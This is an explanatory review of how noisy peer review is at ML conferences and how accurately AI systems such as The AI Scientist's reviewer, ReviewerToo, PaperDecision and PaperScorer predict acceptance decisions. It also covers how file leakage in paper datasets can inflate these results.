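The experiment also changed how authors behaved. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score, although the organizers had asked them to answer both sets of reviews. The acceptance rate was 22.7% for duplicated papers and 25.8% for the others. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect such behavior explains the difference.

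Finally, the derivation assumes that a predictor can work out *p* exactly. A paper's chance of acceptance may depend partly on things outside the manuscript, such as how well its authors answer criticism. If so, the ceiling for a program that sees only the paper is lower by an unknown amount.

### A newer estimate for ICLR

Most prediction tests use ICLR papers, but ICLR has no experiment of this kind. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) instead estimated the noise from 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang separated paper quality from reviewer noise using the differences between reviewers of the same paper. Quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. Huang then fitted a rule that predicts the decision from the average and spread of a paper's scores, and used it to simulate two committees for every paper.

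With the number of reviewers ICLR used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. For 2025, estimated disagreement fell from 30.3% with two reviewers per committee to 26.7% with three and 24.2% with four. With four, the second committee rejected about a third of the papers that the first had accepted, compared with half at NeurIPS, partly because ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers it decides on. At the real acceptance rate, disagreement of 24.2% would put the ceiling between 76% and 86%, whatever the distribution of *p*.

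These estimates are probably too low. When Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment using four reviewers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, compared with the observed 26.6% on decided papers. One likely reason is that the public ICLR scores were recorded after discussion had brought reviewers closer together, and the method counts some of that convergence as agreement about quality. The simulated area chairs also all follow one fixed rule, whereas real ones vary. Adding random variation to their decisions raised the estimate to 25.7%.

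The test couldn't determine how noisy reviewers are, because simulated reviewers about twice as noisy also gave a plausible result, 25.6%. Huang makes no claim about the size of the overall error.

There is no clear evidence that decisions are becoming more random. For committees of two, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but with withdrawn papers included, the rise was 0.21 points a year, which could be due to chance.

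### One reviewer against another

Committees pool several opinions, so their agreement shows little about how well one person predicts another's judgment. Baumann and colleagues compared 112,180 pairs of human scores, each pair on the same ICLR 2026 paper, using ratings from before the rebuttal. The correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Averaging makes such noisy scores more useful. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* reviewers should correlate at

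*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For four reviewers and *r* = 0.18, this gives 0.47. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average first-round scores correlated at 0.575, so the ICLR 2026 ratings appear to have been noisier.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether two sets of reviewers preferred the same paper. Over 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, the two sets agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If scores followed a bell curve, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.34.

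The 61% concerns which of two papers is better, not whether to accept them, so it is not comparable with the 73% or 77% agreement between committees. Bao and colleagues use it as a benchmark for a model that predicts which of two research hypotheses a scientist will rate higher. In biology, the model was right in 62% to 69% of cases, depending on which quality was rated, but ranking hypotheses is a different task from reviewing papers.

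### Reviewers against their own decision

A third kind of human baseline measures how well reviewers' scores predict the decisions on the papers they reviewed. This is circular, because the area chair used those scores to make the decisions. Suppose four reviewers rate papers by rolling dice, and the area chair accepts the papers with the highest averages. Each reviewer's ratings will correlate at 0.5 with the averages that determine the decisions, but a person or model that hasn't seen the ratings would do no better than chance.

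Baumann and colleagues report an AUC of 0.822 for average human scores and 0.710 for those from AI-written reviews. Both sets of scores came from official reviews that the area chairs had in front of them, so both AUCs are inflated as measures of independent prediction. The human average also had an advantage because it was usually based on more reviews. Each paper had about four reviews, and detectors labeled only 21% of all reviews as AI-generated. The gap doesn't measure how an AI reviewer from outside the process would compare with a human from outside it.

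Wen's 91% accuracy from reviewer ratings is circular in the same way, as is the human figure published for ReviewerToo, another AI reviewer.

### A comparison with a held-out reviewer

A fairer test sets one reviewer aside and compares how well that reviewer and a model predict what the others thought. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) ran this test on ICLR 2027 submissions while they were still under review, so no model could have memorized the decisions. Across all 36,464 active submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's first rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

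Guo then asked models to review a sample of 119 submissions and estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. For each paper, Guo picked one human reviewer at random and compared that reviewer's rating and the model's percentile with the other two reviewers' average rating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned percentiles for 99 papers, and two OpenAI models did so for all 119.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation | One reviewer's correlation | Difference (95% interval) |
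|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | +0.21 (−0.01 to +0.42) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.17 (−0.04 to +0.36) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | +0.17 (−0.04 to +0.37) |

All three models did better than the single reviewer, but the interval for each difference includes zero. The models' percentiles are finer than the reviewers' four-point scale, which might have helped the models. When Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels, the differences stayed about the same, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 moved just above zero (+0.02 to +0.42). On a separate sample of 24 papers, 16 of 20 models did better than the single reviewer.

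The correlations look low partly because the average of two reviewers' scores is noisy. A correlation of 0.20 with that average implies that two individual reviewers correlate at about 0.15. If so, even a perfect prediction of each paper's average score across many reviewers would correlate with the two-reviewer average at only about 0.5.

A single reviewer is also a weak baseline, since conferences rely on several. By the same calculation, the average of three new reviewers would reach about 0.30. The two OpenAI models match that and Claude Opus 5.5 exceeds it, but the samples are too small to establish either result.

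Guo's comparison covers only papers that were also on arXiv, which had slightly higher ratings than the rest. It measures agreement with first-round ratings, which reviewers gave before the rebuttal and discussion. Guo preregistered further tests that will compare the models with ICLR's decisions once the conference announces them.

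## How well do AI systems predict decisions?

Published accuracies range from about 55% to 82%, but higher accuracy does not necessarily mean a better system, because the tests differ in what the system reads, how the researchers picked the papers, and what share of those papers the conference had accepted.

The main results come from four groups. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer built into The AI Scientist. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) simulated a panel of reviewers with different temperaments. *ICLR 2026 Acceptance Prediction* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues) presented PaperDecision, which imitates the whole reviewing process. Konan and colleagues compared PaperScorer with general models, coding agents and DeepReview.

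| System | Input | Test papers | Accepted in test | Metric | Result | Human figure quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | Text | 1,000 from ICLR 2017–2024 | 35% | Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | Text | About 1,000 from ICLR 2025 | 44% | Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| ReviewerToo | Text, related literature | 1,963 from ICLR 2025 | 45% | Accuracy | 81.8% | 83.9% |
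| PaperDecision | Paper, human reviews, rebuttals | ICLR 2025 | 43% | Accuracy | 81.9% | None |
| PaperScorer | Page images | 1,670 from ICLR 2025–2026 | 50% | Accuracy | 68.3% | None |
| PaperScorer | Page images | About 1,415 from arXiv | 50% | Accuracy | 77.5% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Page images | ICLR 2025–2026 | 50% | Accuracy | 65.6% | None |
| DeepReview (14 billion parameters) | Text | ICLR 2025–2026 | 50% | Accuracy | 64.9% | None |
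| GPT-5.5 | Text | ICLR 2025–2026 | 50% | Accuracy | 64.4% | None |
| Claude Code | Text, page images | ICLR 2025–2026 | 50% | Accuracy | 61.2% | None |
| Codex | Text, page images | ICLR 2025–2026 | 50% | Accuracy | 55.3% | None |

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist grades its papers in bulk with an automated reviewer, which its developers checked against real conference decisions. They tested the first version, from 2024, on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. It had an accuracy of 70% and a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Its accept F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the human committees at NeurIPS 2021. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, partly because every accepted paper in the test files included its authors' names.

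The 2026 version uses o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model receives the paper's text and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and writes five separate reviews from the same prompt, so the reviews differ only because text generation is random. It then takes the role of area chair, reads all five reviews with instructions to be critical and look for consensus, and writes a meta-review with a decision. Combining five reviews reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time.

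*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the article, includes the tests behind this design. Adding example reviews, images of the figures or a round of self-criticism did not help consistently. Using five reviews raised balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77, but the margins of error were about 0.1, and using three reviews gave only 0.66. In the main test, the chosen design reached 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024. Scores often drop like this when researchers pick the best of many designs on a small sample, because the top score is usually partly due to luck.

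Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs on par with humans, and its balanced accuracy supports this. It scores 66% on ICLR 2025 papers, the same as when one NeurIPS committee's decisions are used to predict the other's. But the error rates are reversed. The automated reviewer accepts 52% of the rejected papers and rejects 17% of the accepted ones, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers the first had rejected and rejected 52% of those the first had accepted.

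Yamada and colleagues also report that the reviewer's F1 was higher than the human score of 0.49 by a statistically significant margin, at 0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on those from 2025. But the scores come from sets with different acceptance rates. The human score was measured against the decisions of a NeurIPS committee that had accepted 27% of its papers. ICLR had accepted 35% of the papers in the older set and 44% in the 2025 set, since a program that always rejects would be 65% and 56% accurate on them. On the 2025 set, a program that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.61, well above the human score.

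At the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the reviewer's F1 would be 0.54 for the older papers, which cuts its lead over humans from 0.13 to 0.05, and 0.51 for the 2025 papers, which cuts the lead from 0.17 to 0.02. If we instead adjust the human score, keeping recalls unchanged, a NeurIPS committee would have an F1 of 0.57 on a set where 44% of papers were accepted, 0.10 below the reviewer's. The reviewer keeps that lead because it accepts about two thirds of the 2025 papers, which raises F1 when accepted papers are common. Yamada and colleagues say that the difference between the sets could explain the higher F1. The comparison doesn't show that the reviewer judges papers better than people do.

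The automated reviewer's tendency to accept too many papers matters when it screens machine-written ones. At a conference that accepts 30% of submissions, only about 41% of its accept verdicts would be right. It can be stricter in other settings. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, where one scored high enough for acceptance. With its usual conference prompt, the automated reviewer rated all three below the acceptance threshold. After the developers adjusted the prompt for workshops, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favored, but three papers are too few to test the adjustment.

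### ReviewerToo and its choice of papers

ReviewerToo runs on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It first searches for related work and summarizes it. Several copies of the model then review the paper in different roles, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigor, an empiricist who looks at the experiments, and a permissive reviewer who leans toward acceptance. A metareviewer checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and the literature, discards unsupported ones, and decides whether to accept the paper.

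The roles differ widely in accuracy. The permissive reviewer was right on 46.8% of papers and the critical one on 53.6%, roughly what accepting or rejecting every paper would get. The theorist was the best single role at 71.9%, while a majority vote over all roles reached 75.1% and the metareviewer 81.8%. Letting reviewers read a simulated rebuttal made them worse. The theorist's macro-F1 fell from 71.9% to 63.6%, mostly because it accepted more papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the model defers too readily to authors.

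The 81.8% depends heavily on which papers were tested. Sahu and colleagues included every oral and spotlight (an honor just below an oral) but fewer than a tenth of the posters.

| | All ICLR 2025 submissions | ReviewerToo's test |
|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights | 593 (5%) | 593 (30%) |
| Posters | 3,115 (27%) | 300 (15%) |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 7,894 (68%) | 1,000 (51%) |
| Desk-rejected | 70 (1%) | 70 (4%) |
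| Total | 11,672 | 1,963 |

Two thirds of the accepted papers in the test were orals or spotlights, compared with 16% at the conference. Reviewers had mostly rated these papers highly, so they should be easier to recognize than posters that barely got in. A system that recognizes 90% of orals and spotlights and 70% of posters would have an accept recall of 83% in this test but 73% on the conference's mix. The reject class is also easier than usual, because withdrawn papers tend to be weak and made up half of its 1,000 papers, compared with 36% at the conference.

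The published figures for the metareviewer also don't fit the test as described. ICLR had accepted 45% of these papers, so an accuracy of 81.8% and an average recall of 80.1% would require an average precision of about 87%, but Sahu and colleagues report 79.3%. The three figures would fit if about a third of the papers had been accepted. Either some papers dropped out of the calculation or one of the figures is wrong.

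The claim that ReviewerToo comes within about two points of the average human is based on a comparison with the papers' own reviewers, who helped decide the outcome. Those reviewers matched 83.9% of decisions, but that figure also depends on how their ratings are converted into verdicts and whether each reviewer is counted separately or their ratings are averaged first. An independent committee at NeurIPS 2021 matched only 73% of decisions, though ReviewerToo's sample was selected to include more strong papers.

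### PaperDecision reads the reviews

PaperDecision, from January 2026, divides the work among four agents. One reviews the paper, a second summarizes the human reviews and judges how reliable they are, a third studies the rebuttal and whether it changed reviewers' minds, and the fourth makes the decision. Because the system uses the human reviews, its task is easier than predicting decisions from the paper alone.

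Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.44% for ICLR 2025 in their summary but 81.92% in their results table. The best version, which uses GPT-5.2, was right in 85.6% of its accept verdicts and 80.0% of its reject verdicts. Together with the 81.92% accuracy, these figures imply that ICLR had accepted about 43% of the test papers, which matches its acceptance rate when withdrawn papers are left out. They also imply that the system correctly identified about 70% of the accepted papers and 91% of the rejected ones.

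82% is not especially high for a system that reads the reviews. Wen's cutoff on the average rating reached about 91%, though withdrawn papers made that test easier. In Zhang and colleagues' own analysis, the average rating had a correlation of 0.705 with acceptance, the highest of any feature they examined. The paper's novelty, as judged by their agents, had a correlation of 0.27.

With the same four agents, accuracy ranged from 45.9% with Kimi-VL, a small open model, to 81.9% with GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues say that a single agent going straight from paper to decision did much worse than the full system. They also published predictions for about 13,000 ICLR 2026 papers, made while the decisions were still hidden.

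### PaperScorer and its competitors

Konan and colleagues trained PaperScorer by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the correct answers in a set of examples more likely. Each example was a paper followed by "Accept" or "Reject". They trained the ICLR version on 21,141 papers, half of them accepted, and used each paper twice. Before training, they removed authors' names, acknowledgments, links to code, and everything from the reference list onward.

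On 1,670 other papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, the version that reads page images was right 68.3% of the time, and the text version, which has no access to figures, was right 66.0% of the time. Before training, the same models scored 54.1% and 49.9%, so nearly all of the ability came from the training examples. Versions with 3 billion or 14 billion parameters performed about as well as those with 7 billion.

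PaperScorer's accuracy on the arXiv collection rose from 71.5% with about 21,000 training papers to 77.5% with about 71,000. But this collection has weak reject labels, and authors may have revised the accepted papers after review. General models that had not trained on the collection did only slightly better on it than on ICLR papers. Their best score was 68.5% on arXiv and 65.6% on ICLR. The rest of the gap between PaperScorer's arXiv and ICLR scores must come from what it learned from the arXiv collection, which could include real signs of quality as well as quirks of how the papers were gathered.

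Among the competitors on ICLR papers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash came closest at 65.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.1%. To get these scores, Konan and colleagues used a separate sample to look for a better cutoff for each model's rating, and kept the new cutoff if it improved accuracy. Without that step, Gemini 3 Flash predicted acceptance for almost every paper.

DeepReview, which was trained on human reviews, scored 64.9% in its 14-billion-parameter version and 59.7% in its 7-billion-parameter version. It predicted decisions less accurately than PaperScorer, despite being trained on much richer material. Its developers also wanted it to write useful reviews, so its lower accuracy doesn't make it the worse reviewer. DeepReview's training data ended with ICLR 2024, whereas PaperScorer's included papers from both years in the test.

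The coding agents did worse than simpler uses of similar models. Codex, running GPT-5.5, accepted only 10% of the papers, when the correct share was half, and was 55.3% accurate. GPT-5.5 without the agent was 64.4% accurate. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, accepted 27% and was 61.2% accurate. Both agents ranked papers about as well as the other general models or better, so their low accuracy comes largely from rejecting too many papers.

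A much cruder method is only about seven percentage points less accurate than PaperScorer. Konan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to features such as word count, sentence length and references to figures. It correctly predicted the decisions on 61.1% of ICLR papers, and paper length carried the most weight.

### Why training on decisions beat reinforcement learning

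Konan and colleagues also tried to teach the same Qwen models to reason before deciding. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. On ICLR papers, the models reached only 56.1% with text and 55.0% with page images.

For each paper, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. An answer earned 0.8 for the right verdict and 0.2 for following the required format:

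reward = 0.8 × (verdict correct) + 0.2 × (format correct)

Training then made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for the eight answers to the same paper, and less likely if it was below. The model therefore learned nothing from a paper when all eight answers earned the same reward.

This was a serious problem because the untrained models accepted about 99% of papers. If each answer has a 99% chance of being "Accept", all eight will agree on at least 92% of papers (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). When all eight accept a paper that ICLR rejected, the model has no correct answer to learn from.

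The reward for format hid the lack of progress in predicting decisions. In a balanced training set, a model that accepts every paper receives an average reward of 0.4 for its verdicts. Learning the format raises the average to 0.6 without improving any decisions. Konan and colleagues saw rewards rise during training while the bias toward acceptance remained. After training, the text model still accepted 93% of the test papers.

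Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because the correct word is always part of the example. The penalty for each paper is

loss = −ln P(correct word)

A model that gives "Accept" a 99% probability has a loss of 4.6 if the paper was rejected and 0.01 if it was accepted. Training corrects the mistake on a rejected paper even if the model would almost never have written "Reject".

Another reason, according to Konan and colleagues, is that a single accept-or-reject outcome is a weak and noisy signal for judging a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning could run to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text version, and one reward applied to all of it. A sound analysis gets a low reward if the committee happened to decide the other way. Fine-tuning uses the same noisy labels but only adjusts the probability of one word.

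The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task. The Gemini and GPT models reasoned at length and reached about 65%. Konan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning once with text and once with images, and both times they started from a model that accepted nearly every paper. If the starting model's verdicts had been more balanced, the eight answers would have disagreed more often and given the model more to learn from.

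Written reviews did not help the strongest model either. When Konan and colleagues added Gemini-generated reviews to the page-image version's input, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points on 2025 papers and 2.0 points on 2026 papers.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

Another sample of papers from the same conference would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy *a* measured on *n* papers, the 95% interval is approximately

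*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

With 500 papers and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is plus or minus 4.0 points, so the true accuracy of the 2024 version of The AI Scientist's reviewer could have been from 66% to 74%. With 1,670 papers and 68.3% accuracy, the margin is 2.2 points. Lu and colleagues report margins of 9 or 10 points for their reviewer's accuracy, which is about what the formula gives for 100 papers; for 1,000 papers it gives 3 points.

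Comparing two systems on the same papers is more precise, because a paper that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Konan and colleagues did this with a paired bootstrap. They drew papers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two systems, 10,000 times in all. In the table below, "bootstrap" marks their intervals. The others are calculated from published accuracies and counts.

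| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer minus Gemini 3.1 Pro, ICLR | +3.8 | +0.4 to +7.3 | Bootstrap |
| PaperScorer minus Gemini 3.1 Pro, arXiv | +8.7 | +4.5 to +12.7 | Bootstrap |
| PaperScorer, page images minus text, ICLR | +2.3 | +0.3 to +4.2 | Bootstrap |
| PaperScorer, page images minus text, arXiv | +3.3 | +1.1 to +5.5 | Bootstrap |
| PaperScorer minus Gemini 3 Flash, ICLR | +2.7 | −0.5 to +5.9 | Calculated |
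| ReviewerToo minus average human | −2.1 | −4.5 to +0.3 | Calculated |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer minus NeurIPS committee, 2025 papers | −0.3 | −5.8 to +5.2 | Calculated |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, older papers minus 2025 papers | +3.1 | −1.5 to +7.7 | Calculated |

PaperScorer has a clear advantage on arXiv papers, where page images also clearly help. On ICLR papers, its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro and the benefit of page images are probably real but could be very small.

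Konan and colleagues highlight a 2.7-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash on ICLR papers, but that lead is uncertain. The calculated interval assumes that both models were tested on 1,670 papers and ignores that the papers were the same. A paired test would give a narrower interval, which might exclude zero. General models also vary from run to run. When Konan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 199 arXiv papers twice, its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 60.3%.

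The AI Scientist's reviewer and the NeurIPS committee have almost the same balanced accuracy, but the samples are so small that either could be five points better. The reviewer's three-point drop on newer papers could also be due to chance.

In another experiment, Konan and colleagues gave Claude Code PaperScorer's verdict and confidence before it reviewed each paper. Claude Code's accuracy on 500 ICLR papers rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. It changed its decision on 108 papers, and 73 of those changes were corrections, so the 7.6-point improvement is well beyond chance (95% confidence interval about 3.6 to 11.6 points). But PaperScorer alone scored 69.6% on these papers, and always predicting rejection would have scored 70%, because ICLR had rejected that share of them.

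### Why the figures run from 55% to 82%

Most of the systems have similar balanced accuracy. On ICLR papers from 2025 and later, it is 68% for PaperScorer, 66% for The AI Scientist's reviewer and Gemini 3 Flash, 65% for DeepReview and 64% for GPT-5.5. The NeurIPS committee also scored 66%. The systems differ greatly in size and design, so the narrow range suggests that the papers and the noise in the decisions limit accuracy more than the choice of system does.

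The two results near 82% come from easier tests. PaperDecision reads the human reviews, and ReviewerToo's test set has far more orals and spotlights than a real conference. For an ordinary balanced set of ICLR papers, 82% would be above the estimated noise ceiling of roughly 76% to 80%. PaperScorer's 77.5% is within that range, but its test uses papers from many venues, with inferred reject labels.

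Systems score low for two main reasons. Some, such as Codex, rank papers reasonably well but accept far too few or too many. Others have too little information. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o-mini read only abstracts, and the best method reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.112, even after adjustment. On a balanced set, that would correspond to an accuracy of about 56%, while PaperScorer's 68.3% corresponds to a kappa of 0.37.

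The general models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest available. Guo tested newer models, but only against reviewers' ratings, and those results can't be converted into an accuracy for predicting decisions.

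## Can a system read the decision from the file?

A system can predict acceptance well without judging any research if accepted and rejected papers come in recognizably different files. This problem, called file leakage, usually starts with how researchers collect the papers. If they download the latest file for every paper, they get anonymous submissions for the rejected papers and camera-ready versions for the accepted ones, which include names, affiliations, acknowledgments and often a link to the code.

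Some differences between files are fair clues. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted 44% of papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material, and 33% of papers without any. If reviewers could see that material, a system may use it too. A code link that authors added after acceptance is a leak, because it is a result of the decision.

### What an audit found

Konan and colleagues searched several collections of ICLR papers for six kinds of telltale marks. Each cell below shows the percentage of accepted papers with the mark, followed by the percentage of rejected papers with it.

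| Mark | The AI Scientist, 2022 papers | DeepReview, 2024 papers | DeepReview, 2025 papers | Unprocessed ICLR 2024 files | PaperScorer's ICLR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' names | 100 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Affiliation before the abstract | 53.8 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 51.1 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 |
| Acknowledgments | 74.5 / 2.8 | 16.4 / 2.8 | 4.9 / 2.8 | 73.9 / 1.7 | 0.9 / 1.7 |
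| Affiliation in acknowledgments | 48.9 / 0.9 | 4.4 / 1.1 | 1.3 / 0.6 | 31.8 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| GitHub link in the abstract | 0 / 0 | 4.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 22.5 / 1.1 | 0 / 0 |
| LaTeX or markdown source | 0 / 0 | 78.7 / 41.2 | 53.0 / 37.8 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 |
| Balanced accuracy of the best single mark | over 99% | 69% | 58% | over 99% | 50% |

The last row, calculated from the audit's percentages, is the score of a program that checks only for one mark. On the papers used to test The AI Scientist's first reviewer, checking for names would predict decisions almost perfectly. On DeepReview's 2024 papers, checking for leftover source code would do about as well as PaperScorer does when it reads whole papers from clean files.

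Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) disclosed in *The AI Scientist* that they used original submissions for the rejected papers and camera-ready files for the accepted ones. They wrote that OpenReview had no other version of the accepted papers. But Konan and colleagues list the original submissions of accepted 2022 papers as public, so using original submissions for both groups may have been possible.

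The leak in DeepReview's data came from an attempt to get cleaner text. For *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted papers to markdown, a simple text format. They preferred to convert from LaTeX, the code in which authors typeset their papers, when arXiv had it. Text converted from LaTeX can contain leftover commands, such as the one that begins an equation. Accepted papers are on arXiv more often than rejected ones, as Jung and colleagues found, so they are more likely to contain these commands.

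Whether a paper is on arXiv may partly result from the decision. In Jung and colleagues' data, papers posted at or after submission had an acceptance rate about 6.4 points higher than papers posted earlier. They interpret later posting as a sign that a paper was ready, but some authors may instead be waiting for an acceptance before they post.

Many other studies are hard to check because they don't report which version of the papers they used. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, looked at eight studies of AI reviewing and found that seven, including ReviewerToo, left the version unspecified.

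### Did the systems use these marks?

The audit shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a given system used it. The AI Scientist's first reviewer apparently made little use of authors' names. It rejected 39% of the accepted papers even though they showed those names, and its balanced accuracy was only 65%. The reviewer was GPT-4o with a prompt and one example review. Its developers had not trained it on past decisions, so it had no chance to learn that authors' names indicated acceptance.

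Camera-ready files could still affect a reviewer model that relies only on a prompt, because authors improve their papers before publication. Lu measured this with 2,054 submissions to EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference whose reviewing system keeps both the initial draft and the camera-ready version. Four models rated the two versions about equally. But when Lu removed the names and affiliations, the larger model in each of the two families tested rated the camera-ready text higher than the draft (3.78 versus 3.66 for gpt-oss-120b, and 3.88 versus 3.81 for Qwen3.5-27B). Visible author information lowered the ratings from three of the four models, which hid the effect of the better text. Camera-ready files may therefore raise or lower such a model's ratings of accepted papers.

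The risk is greater for models trained on past decisions, because training strengthens their reliance on any feature that correlates with the right answer. DeepReview was trained on files with the source-code leak but doesn't seem to have relied on it much. Zhu and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter DeepReview model was 64.1% accurate on ICLR 2024 papers. A program that only looked for leftover source code would have scored about 67%, if such code was as common in the test papers as in the audited set. The same DeepReview model was 64.9% accurate on Konan and colleagues' cleaned files, which had almost no leftover source code.

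In an early experiment with page images, a network clearly used a leak. Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, trained an image classifier to recognize good computer-vision papers by their look alone. Its input was eight pages shrunk into one image of 224 by 224 pixels, too small for the text to be legible. Rejected papers were not public, so Huang instead used papers from workshops, the smaller events held alongside a conference. The published files had a header on the first page that differed between conference and workshop papers. With the header left in, the network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test papers.

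Huang removed the header and dropped papers shorter than seven pages, because some workshops had lower page limits. Accuracy was then 92% on papers from 2018, compared with 80% for calling every paper good. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's classifications suggest that page limits may still have mattered. In papers classified as bad, the maps often highlighted a partly empty last page. The network also gave Huang's own paper a 97.4% chance of being bad, which Huang attributed mainly to incomplete pages. The 92% measures how well the network separates conference papers from workshop papers, and rejected conference submissions may look quite different from either.

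Later work with cleaner data gives some support to the idea that appearance predicts acceptance. Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into a single image and trained PaperScorer on such images. A model asked to transcribe the text recovered about 30% of it, compared with 80% from full-size pages, but PaperScorer's accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%. Layout and figures probably contribute to its predictions, although some of the text was still readable. Reviewers see the layout too, so using it counts as leakage only if it changed after the decision.

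### Masking the names is not enough

For accepted ICLR 2024 papers, only the camera-ready versions are public, and their layout did change after the decision. Konan and colleagues tried to anonymize these files by deleting names, affiliations, acknowledgments and code links from the text and painting over them in the page images. The model that reads page images was still unusually accurate on 2024 papers.

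The cause was the space the deleted items had occupied. An author list takes up more room than the anonymous line it replaces, so it pushes everything below it down the page. In 2024, the average height at which the introduction began differed clearly between accepted and rejected papers, while in other years it was about the same. The position of the text was informative enough without the names. The version of PaperScorer that reads extracted text was mostly unaffected.

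For their arXiv collection, they avoided the problem by removing the identifying parts from each paper's LaTeX source and re-typesetting it in the conference's anonymous format. The text is then laid out as it would be in a submission. This works only when the source is available, and it can't undo authors' changes to the content.

### Papers revised after the reviews

PaperScorer's ICLR files pass the audit, but they are the revised versions from the rebuttal, so the reviews have already influenced the text. For instance, authors may have added an experiment that a reviewer requested or toned down a claim.

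Area chairs can also read these revisions, so it is reasonable to use them to reconstruct the final decision. They are less suitable for estimating how well a system would advise an author before submission. *Re2* (2025), a collection of papers, reviews and rebuttals built to address this problem, describes revised papers as a fatal flaw in most earlier datasets, because the reviewers' comments refer to a text that the model is never given.

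Revised files could make prediction easier. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR papers with low or borderline ratings were more likely to be accepted when their authors wrote longer replies. If these authors also revised more, the amount of text they marked in color as new would be a clue to how the rebuttal went. Revision could also make prediction harder, because authors can fix the faults that would have identified a weak paper. The size of either effect is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by having the same model judge the original and revised versions of ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023, since both are public.

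For later years, researchers have to save the original files before authors replace them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) used 50 ICLR 2026 papers downloaded after the decisions but before new versions appeared. It treats these as the manuscripts that reviewers saw, but they would include any changes authors had uploaded during the rebuttal. For *Nature Communications*, the study used manuscripts from Research Square, a preprint site where authors can post a paper when they submit it to a journal. The site keeps the original even if the journal never publishes the paper.

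### Inferred rejections on arXiv

PaperScorer reached its highest accuracy, 77.5%, on the arXiv collection, where a reject label means only that a paper used a conference's template but did not appear in its proceedings. Konan and colleagues drew the collection from 434,579 machine-learning papers, leaving out workshop papers, short papers and other unsuitable cases.

The accept labels are fairly reliable because they depend on a matching title in a published list of accepted papers. A paper could get a reject label without having been rejected if its authors used the template without submitting the paper, withdrew it, or changed its title after acceptance. These errors can make the test easier. If many of the "rejected" papers are unfinished drafts that no committee saw, a model can score well by recognizing drafts.

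Accepted papers may also have stronger content. Konan and colleagues note that authors often uploaded them after review, so the text can include improvements reviewers requested and material that fits only within the longer page limit for final versions. After cleaning, accepted papers still had more text, figures and citations. Konan and colleagues attribute this to real differences in content, but for the arXiv papers, some of the difference could have arisen after acceptance.

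One comparison fits this explanation. The version of PaperScorer trained on ICLR's own files correctly identified 69% of accepted papers in the ICLR test, but 78% of accepted ICLR papers from the arXiv collection. The second figure comes from a set of only 105 papers, about half of them accepted, so chance could account for the difference.

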